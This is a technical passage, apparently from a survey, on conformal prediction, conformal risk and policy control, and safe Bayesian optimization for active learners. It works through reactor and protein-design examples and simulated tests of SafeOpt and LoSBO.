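Wrong weights can reduce an interval's coverage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) restates a bound on this loss of coverage, which is at most half the average absolute difference between the ratios used and the true ratios. Ignoring the shift in the reactor means using a ratio of 1 where the true ratio is 1.5 or 0.5. The bound is then 25 percentage points, so an 80% interval might cover as little as 55%.

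### One round of feedback

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) addresses the dependence of new queries on earlier results. Its motivating example is protein design, in which a laboratory measures a batch of sequences, fits a model and uses it to propose a better sequence. The paper formally defines feedback covariate shift for a single round, in which the training data are independent draws from one distribution and determine the distribution of the next query.

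A single likelihood ratio no longer works, because different data would have led to a different query distribution. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore compute a separate weight for each old batch and each candidate outcome y. They replace the old batch in the training data with the new query and y, then work out which query distribution the learner would have produced from the altered data. The weight is proportional to the old batch's probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the original training distribution. With these weights, full conformal prediction sets again contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any number of training points.

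The calculation needs the query distribution, which is usually unknown when data shift for reasons outside the laboratory's control. In design problems, the distribution is known because the laboratory chooses it. Fannjiang and colleagues, for example, sample a protein x with probability proportional to exp(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is its predicted fitness and λ sets how strongly the sampling favors high predictions. With λ = 4, a protein with a predicted fitness of 1.0 is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.5.

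The learner therefore has to choose at random. Many acquisition rules, including SafeOpt's, instead always run the highest-scoring query. Under such a rule, the altered data would rarely lead to exactly the old batch's setting, so nearly all old batches get zero weight and the interval is usually infinite.

Refitting the model for every batch and every candidate takes a lot of computation. With 96 training proteins and 111 candidate values, a direct calculation requires 97 × 111 = 10,767 fits. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, a shortcut reduces this to 97. Splitting the data into training and calibration parts also reduces the computation. If the learner's choice depends only on the training part, the calibration part is independent of the new query, and the simpler weights of Tibshirani and colleagues apply. But then the learner can't use the calibration results to choose its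 query.

### Many rounds, and the order of the data

An active learner repeats this cycle many times, and each query depends on all the results before it. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) call this multistep feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. Their theorem applies to any data with a joint probability density, so it covers this shift as a special case.

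The argument starts with a set of results whose order has been hidden. One of them is the newest, and the question is how likely each is to be that one. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(result i is the newest) = (sum of f over the orderings that end with i) / (sum of f over all orderings),

where f is the probability density of seeing the results in a given order. If the data are exchangeable, f is the same for every ordering and each of n + 1 results has a probability of 1/(n + 1), which is the ranking argument of standard conformal prediction. If they are not, the probabilities are unequal, but they still work as weights. The newest error lies below the weighted 1 − α quantile with a probability of at least 1 − α, and replacing the unknown error with infinity can only widen the interval. Coverage therefore needs only the relative probability of each ordering. Prinster and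 colleagues note that a close reading of Tibshirani and colleagues already implies this, although the 2019 paper never states it.

For an active learner, f splits into two products:

f = ∏ p(xⱼ | all earlier results) × ∏ p(yⱼ | xⱼ).

The second product contains the unknown probability of each outcome given its query. If a batch at 160 °C gave a yield of 62%, the probability of that yield at that temperature appears once in every ordering, regardless of the batch's position. This product is therefore the same for all orderings and cancels. Only the first product remains. It contains the probabilities with which the learner chose its queries, which the laboratory's software can calculate.

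Suppose a learner can run the reactor at 140, 160 or 180 °C. It picks the first temperature uniformly at random and then favours temperatures far from those it has already tried. It has now tried each temperature once, and these are the probabilities of its choices in each possible order.

| Order (°C) | Second choice | Third choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 160, 180 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
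| 160, 140, 180 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 140, 180, 160 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 180, 140, 160 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 160, 180, 140 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 180, 160, 140 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 1.92, and the two orders that end at 160 °C contribute 0.72. The batch at 160 °C therefore has a weight of 37.5%, and the other two have about 31% each. This learner tends to test extreme temperatures early, so the middle temperature is most likely to have come last. Three batches are far too few for a useful interval, but the same calculation works for thirty.

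The theorem for active learners still has conditions. The relationship between temperature and yield must not change, so deposits in the vessel would invalidate the guarantee. The run must begin with independent random queries rather than hand-picked settings. A technician also can't overrule the software's choice, because that would change the probability of selecting each setting.

A growing safe set causes a different problem. If the initial batches all came from 133 to 167 °C and the first chosen query is at 170 °C, that batch could not have come earlier in any ordering, so it receives all the weight and the interval is infinite. The guarantee still holds, but the interval gives no information about the first step outside the sampled range, where a safe learner most needs a warning.

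### The cost of counting orderings

With 32 initial batches and 10 chosen ones, the full calculation has a term for each of the 42! orderings, or about 10⁵¹ terms. Because the initial batches are independent and the learner's model ignores the order of its training data, the number of terms falls to 33 × 34 × … × 42, still about 5 × 10¹⁵. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the choice probabilities from the last d steps. With d = 3, the calculation has 40 × 41 × 42 = 68,880 terms.

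The proof of coverage does not apply to this shortcut. Prinster and colleagues say only that a larger d approximates the guarantee better, and they give no bound for a particular d. In the three-temperature example, keeping only the last choice gives the batch at 160 °C a weight of 27% and the others 36% each. This makes the 160 °C batch the least likely to be the newest, although it was the most likely under the exact calculation.

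Barber and Tibshirani show that when a conformal method uses approximate probabilities for the orderings, its miss rate exceeds α by at most the total variation distance between the approximate and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the example it is 0.10, so for these three batches an interval meant to miss 20% of the time could miss up to 30% of the time. For a long run, computing the distance would require the exact weights that the shortcut was meant to avoid, so the evidence for small values of d comes from simulations.

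Either calculation can still give an infinite interval when the newest query holds more than a share α of the weight. Prinster and colleagues suggest capping the learner's preference for any one query to prevent this. If each calibration point has a weight of 1 and α = 0.1, the cap is about 3.6 with 32 calibration points and 11 with 100. The learner therefore has to limit its exploration at first and can explore more freely once it has more data.

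### Correcting after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference avoids these probabilities altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working miss level αₜ and update it after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and their step size γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss. If the level falls below zero, the next interval is infinite and cannot miss.

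The proof depends on that last rule, which keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. As a result, for any sequence of data, the miss rate over T rounds differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). When the starting level α₁ is also 0.1, the bound is 181/T. For 50 experiments that is 3.6, which is useless because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of α takes 3,620 experiments.

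A larger step size γ tightens the bound, to 0.2 for 50 experiments when γ = 0.1. But a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and a finite interval at that level needs at least 99 calibration scores.

The long-run average also does not show which queries the learner misses on. A learner that makes nine routine queries for every exploratory one could miss on every exploratory query and still have a miss rate of 10%. Gibbs and Candès bound the error at individual steps, but only under assumptions that include a fixed model, and an active learner refits its model repeatedly. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), drops that assumption and bounds coverage over shorter time intervals.

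Adaptive methods also need to see the outcome after each prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each round, the learner either issues a prediction and never learns whether it was right, or requests the outcome and issues no prediction. Over T rounds, it requests an expected T^(2/3) outcomes, or 100 when T = 1,000, and its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most a constant times T^(−1/3). This guarantee still holds only on average over the run, and the proof assumes that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance, so it does not cover a learner that chooses its own experiments.

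### Buying labels within a budget

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, let the learner choose which outcomes to measure, but not which inputs arrive. For example, a model might predict the purity of each vial from a production line. The plant releases a vial if its predicted purity is above a cutoff, and an expensive assay can reveal whether the vial is contaminated. The risk of a cutoff is the fraction of all vials that are contaminated and would still pass. A higher cutoff is safer but wastes more good vials.

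The aim is to lower the cutoff as far as possible while keeping the risk at or below a tolerance α. The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every cutoff the learner ever adopts meets the tolerance. Plant staff can therefore look at the results after each assay and stop whenever they like.

The proof assigns each possible cutoff an imaginary gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the cutoff's risk is below α. Each assay multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(α − r), where λ is the size of the bet and r is 1 if the cutoff would have released a contaminated vial and 0 otherwise. If the true risk is α or more, the bet does not favour the gambler, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 1/δ is therefore strong evidence that the cutoff's risk is below α.

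With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the gambler's wealth must reach 20. Each clean result multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.55. A run of 62 clean results is therefore enough, and each bad result means about 12 more clean ones are needed.

The learner lowers the cutoff past a value only after that value's gambler has reached 20. It would have to pass the lowest safe cutoff to adopt an unsafe one, and the gambler for that lowest safe cutoff has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The chance that the learner ever adopts any unsafe cutoff is therefore at most 5%.

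To save assays, the learner runs each one with a probability q(x) that depends on the vial, and divides the resulting loss r by q(x). A result that had a 25% chance of being measured counts four times, and a vial without an assay counts as zero, so the average over all vials equals the true average loss in expectation. The probability must never fall below a set minimum, or a single result could count for too much.

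Xu and colleagues show that, under a fixed labeling budget, the learner does best to label points in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss given x. Suppose it can assay 30% of the vials, and the standard deviation is 0.4 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half. It should then assay 48% of the first half and 12% of the second. The learner can also use a model's prediction of the loss to reduce noise. A poor prediction slows the learner down but does not invalidate the guarantee.

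Xu and colleagues tested their labelling rules in simulations and on the ImageNet photo dataset, with α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 30%. All the rules kept the rate of safety violations below 5%. For the same number of labels, the targeted rules got closer to the best setting than labelling everything or labelling at random.

The theorem assumes the items are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That may hold for a screening line, but not for a learner that sets the reactor's temperature and so changes which batches are produced.

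### Using an interval to choose the query

A valid interval describes the risk of a query that the learner has already drawn, but does not determine which query to run. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues distinguish this descriptive use of conformal prediction from the prescriptive use, which is choosing queries, and point out that prescriptive use nullifies the coverage guarantee of the earlier methods.

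As with the 1,000 recipes, a learner that runs whichever setting passes tends to pick settings whose intervals are wrong. It computes the intervals using weights that depend on its query probabilities, then changes those probabilities by choosing a setting that passes. Recomputing the intervals with the new probabilities changes which settings pass, which changes the probabilities again. Prinster and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to combine conformal intervals with Bayesian optimization that had this problem. Their own method, conformal policy control, adjusts the query probabilities directly to keep the expected loss within the user's tolerance.

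## Theorems that limit how far a learner may depart from a safe policy

A policy is the probability distribution from which a learner draws its next query. Laboratories often have a policy they trust, such as the mix of settings their staff already use, and a bolder one that an optimizer proposes. Conformal policy control blends the two and uses data from the trusted policy to set how far the blend may depart from it.

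### The boldest policy that looks safe

A learner can use data from a safe policy π₀ to estimate the risk of a policy π that nobody has run. It weights each past query by a likelihood ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction, and takes the average of

(π(x)/π₀(x)) × loss(x)

over the past queries x, where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For any single policy fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average.

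It stops being right on average when the learner uses it to choose between policies, as happened with settings picked by their estimated margins. Suppose the user tolerates violations in 10% of batches, and twenty candidate policies would each cause them in 15%. For simplicity, each candidate gets its own 99 test batches and passes if nine or fewer have violations. Each candidate has a 6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is 71%. The learner would then adopt a policy with an estimated violation rate of at most about 9%, although its true rate is 15%.

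Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues note that it gets worse over repeated rounds, because each bolder policy moves the learner towards settings with little data, where estimates have larger errors for the optimizer to exploit.

Many optimizers instead limit how far a new policy can move from the old one, with a penalty or a maximum distance. No formula converts "at most 10% violations" into a penalty of 0.3 rather than 3, so users have to find the right value by trial and error. In a laboratory, each wrong value they try may cause a violation.

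In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022) tried to use conformal prediction to keep the optimizer in regions where the prediction sets stay narrow at a chosen miss rate. Prinster and colleagues, who include Stanton, list three weaknesses. The method controls only how often the sets miss the outcome, and not other losses such as pressure violations. It also has the circularity described earlier, because the sets and the policy depend on each other. Finally, it did not fully account for the way each query depends on all earlier rounds, a case that Stanton and colleagues acknowledged conformal theory did not yet cover. Stanton and colleagues also had to estimate the ratios between old and new query probabilities, and errors in those estimates void the guarantee.

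### Conformal risk control

Conformal policy control builds on *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), a method for setting a single parameter λ that extends conformal prediction from miss rates to the average of other losses. A larger λ makes the system more cautious, and each calibration item i has a loss Lᵢ(λ) of at most B.

Suppose a laboratory uses a model to flag toxic compounds on plates, and a larger λ makes it flag more of them. The loss for a plate is the share of its toxic compounds that the model fails to flag. With 99 calibration plates, the laboratory chooses the smallest λ for which

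(L₁(λ) + … + L₉₉(λ) + B)/100 ≤ α.

The extra B is the worst possible loss on the next plate. With B = 1 and α = 0.1, the losses on the 99 plates can add up to at most 9. The theorem guarantees that the expected loss on the next plate is at most α. If the plates are independent and the losses have no shared jumps, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 0.08 here, so the rule is only slightly more cautious than necessary. Conformal prediction is the special case in which λ is the width of an interval and the loss is 1 if the interval misses the true value.

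To see why this works, imagine someone who already knows the 100th plate and picks the smallest λ whose average loss over all 100 plates is at most α. If the plates are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new plate is also at most α. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with B, which can only make λ larger. Flagging more compounds never causes the model to miss more toxic ones, so the larger λ is at least as safe.

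That last step fails if the loss can increase as λ increases. For example, the share of flagged compounds that are harmless may go up or down when the model flags more. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B for any α. As with the twenty policies, this happens because the rule takes the boldest setting that passes, and many unsafe settings each have a chance to pass by luck.

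*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) calculates the expected loss for m settings that each have a true risk of p, plus a risk-free fallback. If each unsafe setting independently passes with probability q, the expected loss is p(1 − (1 − q)^m). With p = 0.15 and q = 0.06, this is 0.106 for m = 20 and almost 0.15 for m = 100.

One remedy is to replace each plate's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The replacement losses never increase as λ rises, so the guarantee holds again. But a single bad result at a cautious setting now counts against that plate at every less cautious setting, which can make the rule far too strict.

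### Searching from safe to bold

Prinster and colleagues keep the original losses but change how the rule searches for a setting. Their generalized conformal risk control starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards bolder ones and stops as soon as the average loss, including the extra B, exceeds α. Suppose these averages, from cautious to bold, are 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.15, and α = 0.1. The original rule would choose the setting with 0.08. The generalized rule stops at 0.12 and chooses the setting before it, with 0.09. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already described a rule of this kind, but proved only that it controls the risk as the number of calibration items approaches infinity.

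With few items, the new search can still fail. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three items, shown below for α = 0.10 and B = 0.15.

| Setting | Loss on plate 1 | Loss on plate 2 | Loss on plate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Bold | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Two plates are for calibration and the third is new. A setting passes if its losses on the two calibration plates add up to at most 0.15, since adding B and dividing by three then gives at most 0.10. If plate 1 is new, every setting passes and the rule chooses "bold". If plate 2 is new, "bold" fails and the rule chooses "medium". If plate 3 is new, "medium" fails and the rule chooses "cautious". In each case, the chosen setting has a loss of 0.15 on the new plate, so the expected loss is 0.15, 50% above the target of 0.10.

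The rule fails here because swapping one plate for another changes the chosen setting so much. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α + Kε. K is the fastest rate at which any item's loss can change as λ changes, and ε limits the average change in the chosen λ when one calibration item replaces another. If the laboratory knows K, it can lower the target enough to bring the bound back to α. But K depends on how the world responds to the setting, which the laboratory may not know.

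Other theorems put a price on choosing a setting without assuming that the losses change smoothly. For independent items and B = 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the original rule exceeds α by at most

√(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))),

where m is the number of settings and n the number of calibration items. With 100 settings, the excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 items and 0.018 for 10,000. With 20 settings and 99 items, the bound is 0.155, which is larger than the entire tolerance of 0.1. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the excess really can be of order √(log m/n), so a better proof alone would not remove it.

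*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relates the excess to how much the loss changes when the rule is given one fewer item. Its general bound on the excess is 0.075 for 1,000 items and about 100 settings. For smooth losses whose average crosses α steeply and only once, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of roughly 1/√n.

Angelopoulos also estimates the excess by the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on new datasets drawn at random from the existing one. The estimate is 0.006 for an image classifier that can decline to answer, with 1,000 calibration images, and 0.00007 for a model that outlines tumours, with 500. The actual excess from choosing a setting may therefore be far below the worst case, but he has no proof that the bootstrap estimates are accurate.

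His result and that of Prinster and colleagues overlap, but neither contains the other. Prinster and colleagues' search from safe to bold settings is always at least as cautious as his one-parameter rule, and its stability condition is generally easier to satisfy. His theorem also covers systems with several parameters. Neither result is enough for a learner that chooses its own experiments, because both assume exchangeable data and a parameter that changes the loss.

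### Clipping the new policy

A pressure violation has no such dial. A batch at 170 °C exceeds the limit or it doesn't, and no setting in the software can change that. Conformal policy control therefore puts the dial on the policy, so that it changes how often the learner runs each query. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most α, and an optimized policy πₜ, which can come from any training method. The learner draws its queries from a clipped policy, whose probabilities are proportional to

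min(πₜ(x), β·π₀(x)).

The method caps each query's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the capped probabilities to add up to 100%. This β limits a ratio and is unrelated to the β that sets the width of a Gaussian process's confidence band.

Suppose the safe policy runs the reactor at 150, 160 and 170 °C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the optimized policy uses probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 1% of batches exceed the pressure limit at 150 °C, 5% at 160 °C and 30% at 170 °C.

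| β | 150 °C | 160 °C | 170 °C | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 12.7% |
| 6 (optimized policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 19.6% |

If the learner knew these rates, it could safely raise β to 1.2 with a tolerance of 10%. The rescaling can raise the final probability of a query to more than β times its original value. At β = 2, for instance, the learner is 3.3 times as likely as the safe policy to run an experiment at 170 °C.

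The table also shows why the original form of conformal risk control does not work here. As β increases, the probability of running at 160 °C rises and then falls. If most violations happened at 160 °C, the risk would also rise and then fall, so a bolder policy could look safe after a more cautious one had failed.

### Calibrating the limit

The learner doesn't know the violation rates, so it estimates the risk of each clipped policy from past queries that it did not use to train the optimizer. It weights each query according to how likely the clipped policy is to choose it compared with the policies that produced the data. The exact weights come from the earlier calculation over all possible orderings. The next query is still unknown, so the learner assumes it will have the worst loss, B, and the largest weight any query could have. A value of β passes if the weighted average loss, including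 the unseen query, is at most α.

Suppose B = 1, α = 0.1, and a laboratory has 99 calibration queries from its safe policy, 5 of which caused violations. The 94 safe queries each have a weight of 1. A bolder policy favours the kind of query that caused violations, so those 5 queries and the unseen query have a larger weight.

| Weight of each violation and of the unseen query | Weighted losses | Total weight | Estimated risk | Result |
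|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100 | 0.060 | passes |
| 1.5 | 9 | 103 | 0.087 | passes |
| 2 | 12 | 106 | 0.113 | fails |

The highest weight that passes is about 1.74. If the safe policy had caused 9 violations instead of 5, the estimate would be 0.10 even with equal weights, and the learner could not explore. With n calibration queries, equal weights and no violations, the unseen query still contributes 1/(n + 1) to the estimate, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires at least 9 calibration queries and a tolerance of 0.001 requires at least 999. With fewer, the learner has to stay with the safe policy.

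The learner applies the search from safe to bold to policies by testing a list of β values in increasing order. It stops at the first one that fails and uses the last one that passed, even if a larger β would pass.

The software then has to draw a query from the clipped policy. For a reactor with three possible temperatures, it can easily add up the clipped probabilities and rescale them to total 100%. But there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids, too many for it to add up their probabilities. Rejection sampling avoids this sum. The software draws a proposal from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀(x)/πₜ(x)). If it rejects the proposal, it draws another.

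With β = 1 in the reactor, the software accepts every proposal of 150 or 160 °C and one in six at 170 °C, which amounts to half of all proposals. Rejections use only computing time because they happen before any experiment runs. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and accept with probability min(1, πₜ(x)/(β·π₀(x))). At β = 0.5, this accepts 60% of proposals instead of 30%.

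After the experiment, the learner can add the result to its data, retrain the optimized policy and calibrate β again. The user can also change α without retraining either policy.

### The theorem and its stability term

For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next query is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε.

Here ε limits the average relative change in the chosen β from swapping one query in the calibration data for another. Suppose each β on the list is 50% larger than the one before, and a swap moves the choice by one step in a tenth of cases. Then ε = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the guaranteed limit is 45% higher than the risk the user asked for.

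The learner would have to aim for about 0.05 to guarantee a total of 0.1 with the same ε. In the example with 99 queries and 5 violations, the estimated risk of the safe policy is already 0.06, so the learner could not explore at all. The theorem doesn't provide a value for ε. A laboratory could estimate it by resampling its data, as Angelopoulos does for his stability term, but the estimate would have no guarantee.

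The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that is given the next query's loss and weight in advance. The expected loss is at most α for any β that is fixed without regard to which query comes last and is no larger than the largest β the imaginary learner would accept. The real learner uses worst-case values for the unseen query, so it never chooses a larger β than the imaginary one. But its choice depends on which queries it has already seen, and the ε term accounts for that dependence.

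Clipping makes this penalty easier to bound. If β changes by 5%, no query's probability under the clipped policy rises by more than 5%, so the proof needs no assumption about how smoothly the reactor's pressure changes with temperature. In generalized conformal risk control, by contrast, the constant K depends on the unknown losses.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, like the coverage of a conformal interval. If the chosen policy had a risk of 0.02 in nine laboratories out of ten and 0.8 in the tenth, the average would be 0.098, which meets a target of 0.1. Prinster and colleagues contrast this with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if there is enough evidence that it meets the limit with high probability. Those algorithms protect better against an unlucky dataset, but they can't make an existing unsafe policy safer by reducing how often it takes risks.

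### How realistic the assumptions are

The safe policy must have a true risk of at most α, and a good record doesn't prove that it does. A policy with a true violation rate of 10% would have a 6% chance of five or fewer violations in 99 queries. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing procedure can serve as the safe policy if the user accepts its risk. SafeOpt's requirement is stricter, because every setting in its seed set must be safe.

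The safe policy must also give some probability to every query that the optimized policy might choose. If the safe policy never runs the reactor at 170 °C, β times its probability there is zero, so the learner cannot run that query either. Conformal policy control therefore changes how often the learner runs queries that were already possible under the safe policy, whereas SafeOpt certifies new queries as safe.

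A laboratory can get around this by adding a small probability of new queries to the safe policy. If untested temperatures receive 2% of the probability, they add at most 0.02 to the violation rate. These temperatures can lie beyond an unsafe gap that SafeOpt could not cross. This approach is reasonable if a violation would only spoil a batch, but not if it could burst the vessel. The software can also use the clipped policy from the previous round as the new reference, so that rare queries become more common over several rounds.

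The software must be able to calculate the probability of each query. It can do this with a language model that writes a protein sequence one amino acid at a time, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, but not with an optimizer that only returns a best candidate. The software could instead estimate the probabilities from samples, but the theorem doesn't cover the resulting errors.

As with the weighted intervals, conditions outside the learner's control must stay the same. Prinster and colleagues suggest using statistical tests to detect a change and then recalibrating.

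The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation after many rounds. The software instead treats all past queries as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, and weights each query by its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under that mixture. These weights are exact for the calibration queries in the first round, which all come from the safe policy, but approximate later, when each policy depends on earlier results.

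The weight of the unseen query is also an estimate, even in the first round. The software takes the largest weight among a sample of proposals, and a rare query outside the sample could have a larger one. In the example with 99 queries, the estimated risk was 0.087 when the unseen query and each violation had a weight of 1.5. If the largest possible weight of the unseen query were 3, the estimate would have been 10.5/104.5, or just over 0.100, and that policy would have failed.

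## Simulated tests of whether the guarantees hold

A simulation can test a safety guarantee more thoroughly than a laboratory can. The programmer chooses the true function, so every query can be checked against it, and the whole run can be repeated thousands of times with fresh noise. If a real reactor completes 30 batches without a violation, its operators can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 10%. After 10,000 simulated runs without a violation, that bound falls to 0.03%.

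A simulation's result holds only for the kind of function that the programmer chose. Simulations also add little when every assumption of a theorem is true, because the proof already covers that case. They are most useful when an assumption is false, or when the software takes a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover, as SafeOpt and the weighted conformal methods both do.

### Constants in place of the proven β

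SafeOpt's proof requires a β calculated from the norm bound, the noise and the information gain. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of instead used a constant (2, 3 or 4 in some papers) or another rule of thumb. The value the proof requires often makes the confidence bands so wide that the learner can't explore at all, and the information gain is awkward to compute.

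Their first experiment tested the bands without a learner. They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. On average, the true function left the μ ± 2σ band somewhere in the range in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

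The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with an average of 2,727. The failures must therefore cluster, with some functions leaving the band almost every time and many others almost never. One likely reason is that, as Fiedler and colleagues describe the design, all the measurements lay between 0 and 1 while the check ran from −2 to 2. Far from any data, a band with β = 2 extends only 2 units either side of zero, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10, which would put it outside the band whatever the data.

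The theorem needs the bands to hold everywhere, but a broken band need not lead to an unsafe query, because a safe learner doesn't query settings that far from its data. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself from random safe starting points, for 20 queries per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, which made a sizeable part of the range unsafe, and supplied a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope.

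With β = 2, SafeOpt made an unsafe query in 28.62% of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions, and in 3.95% of runs across all of them. The worst case is the fairer test of the theorem, because the theorem covers every function that meets its assumptions. It also matters in practice, because a laboratory with one reactor faces a single function, and its risk may be far above the average.

Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the constant with a β from a proven bound in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. The bound depends on where the queries actually lie instead of on the worst-case information gain. Computing it still requires the norm, so they tried the correct value of 10, one too low and one too high, each with δ = 1%. The table also includes LoSBO, their own alternative to SafeOpt. Performance is 0% if the recommended setting only just meets the safety threshold and 100% if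 it is the best setting.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
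| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe query in a million runs, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. The proven β is always larger than the norm, so here it was more than five times the usual constant of 2. With the norm set too low, the violation rate averaged 0.86%, below the 1% target, but it was 13 times the target on the worst function.

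These percentages depend on the choice of a norm of 10, so they don't estimate how often SafeOpt fails in practice. If measurements had no noise, the theorem would justify β = 2 for any function with a norm of up to 2, so smoother test functions would have produced few violations or none. The functions also had only one input. Fiedler and colleagues generated them in two ways, and at the same norm one of these gave bumpier functions, on which SafeOpt with the proven β performed slightly worse.

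The experiment shows that a constant β of 2 is not safe for every function with the right kernel. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well on real machines with such constants. They conclude that in practice it behaves cautiously but does not enforce a hard limit. A team could tune β by trial and error until the violations stop, but the violations during tuning would happen on the real machine.

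### Why nobody can look up the norm

The row with a norm of 10 shows no violations, but to rely on that result users would need to know the norm of their own function, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that at present they can't find it. They went through the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some formulas build the norm up from the function's exact values at more and more settings, but with any finite number of settings they generally give lower bounds, which don't help with safety.

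Other formulas split the function into slow and fast oscillations and give more weight to the fast ones. They make it clearer what the norm measures, but using them requires a precise description of the function that the learner is trying to discover.

The earlier reactor's kernel had a length scale of 20 °C. Suppose the pressure margin contains a small ripple that repeats every 40 °C over a long range of temperatures. If it repeated every 20 °C instead, its steepest slope would double, but its contribution to the norm would grow about 1,600-fold. A 0.01 bar ripple with the shorter period, too small for many gauges to detect, would contribute as much as a 16 bar ripple with the longer one. An engineer may be able to say how steeply pressure can rise with temperature, but is unlikely to know whether such a small ripple exists.

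Assuming a very large norm doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, raising the assumed norm from 10 to 20 left more than two thirds of runs unable to start. Users also have no intuition for the norm's scale, so they can't tell whether 20 or 2,000 would be cautious for their reactor.

Most other kernel methods avoid this difficulty. The theory of support vector machines, for example, requires the target function to have a finite norm, but the software runs without its value. SafeOpt requires that value to calculate its bands, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of an algorithm that depends on it.

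### Replacing the norm with a slope and a noise limit

Their answer is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It keeps SafeOpt's Gaussian process for choosing informative queries but removes it from the decision about what is safe. After a measurement y at setting x, LoSBO certifies a new setting x′ if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. In the second reactor, with L = 0.2 bar per °C and E = 0.2 bar, a measured margin of 1.1 bar at 70 °C certifies another 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 °C.

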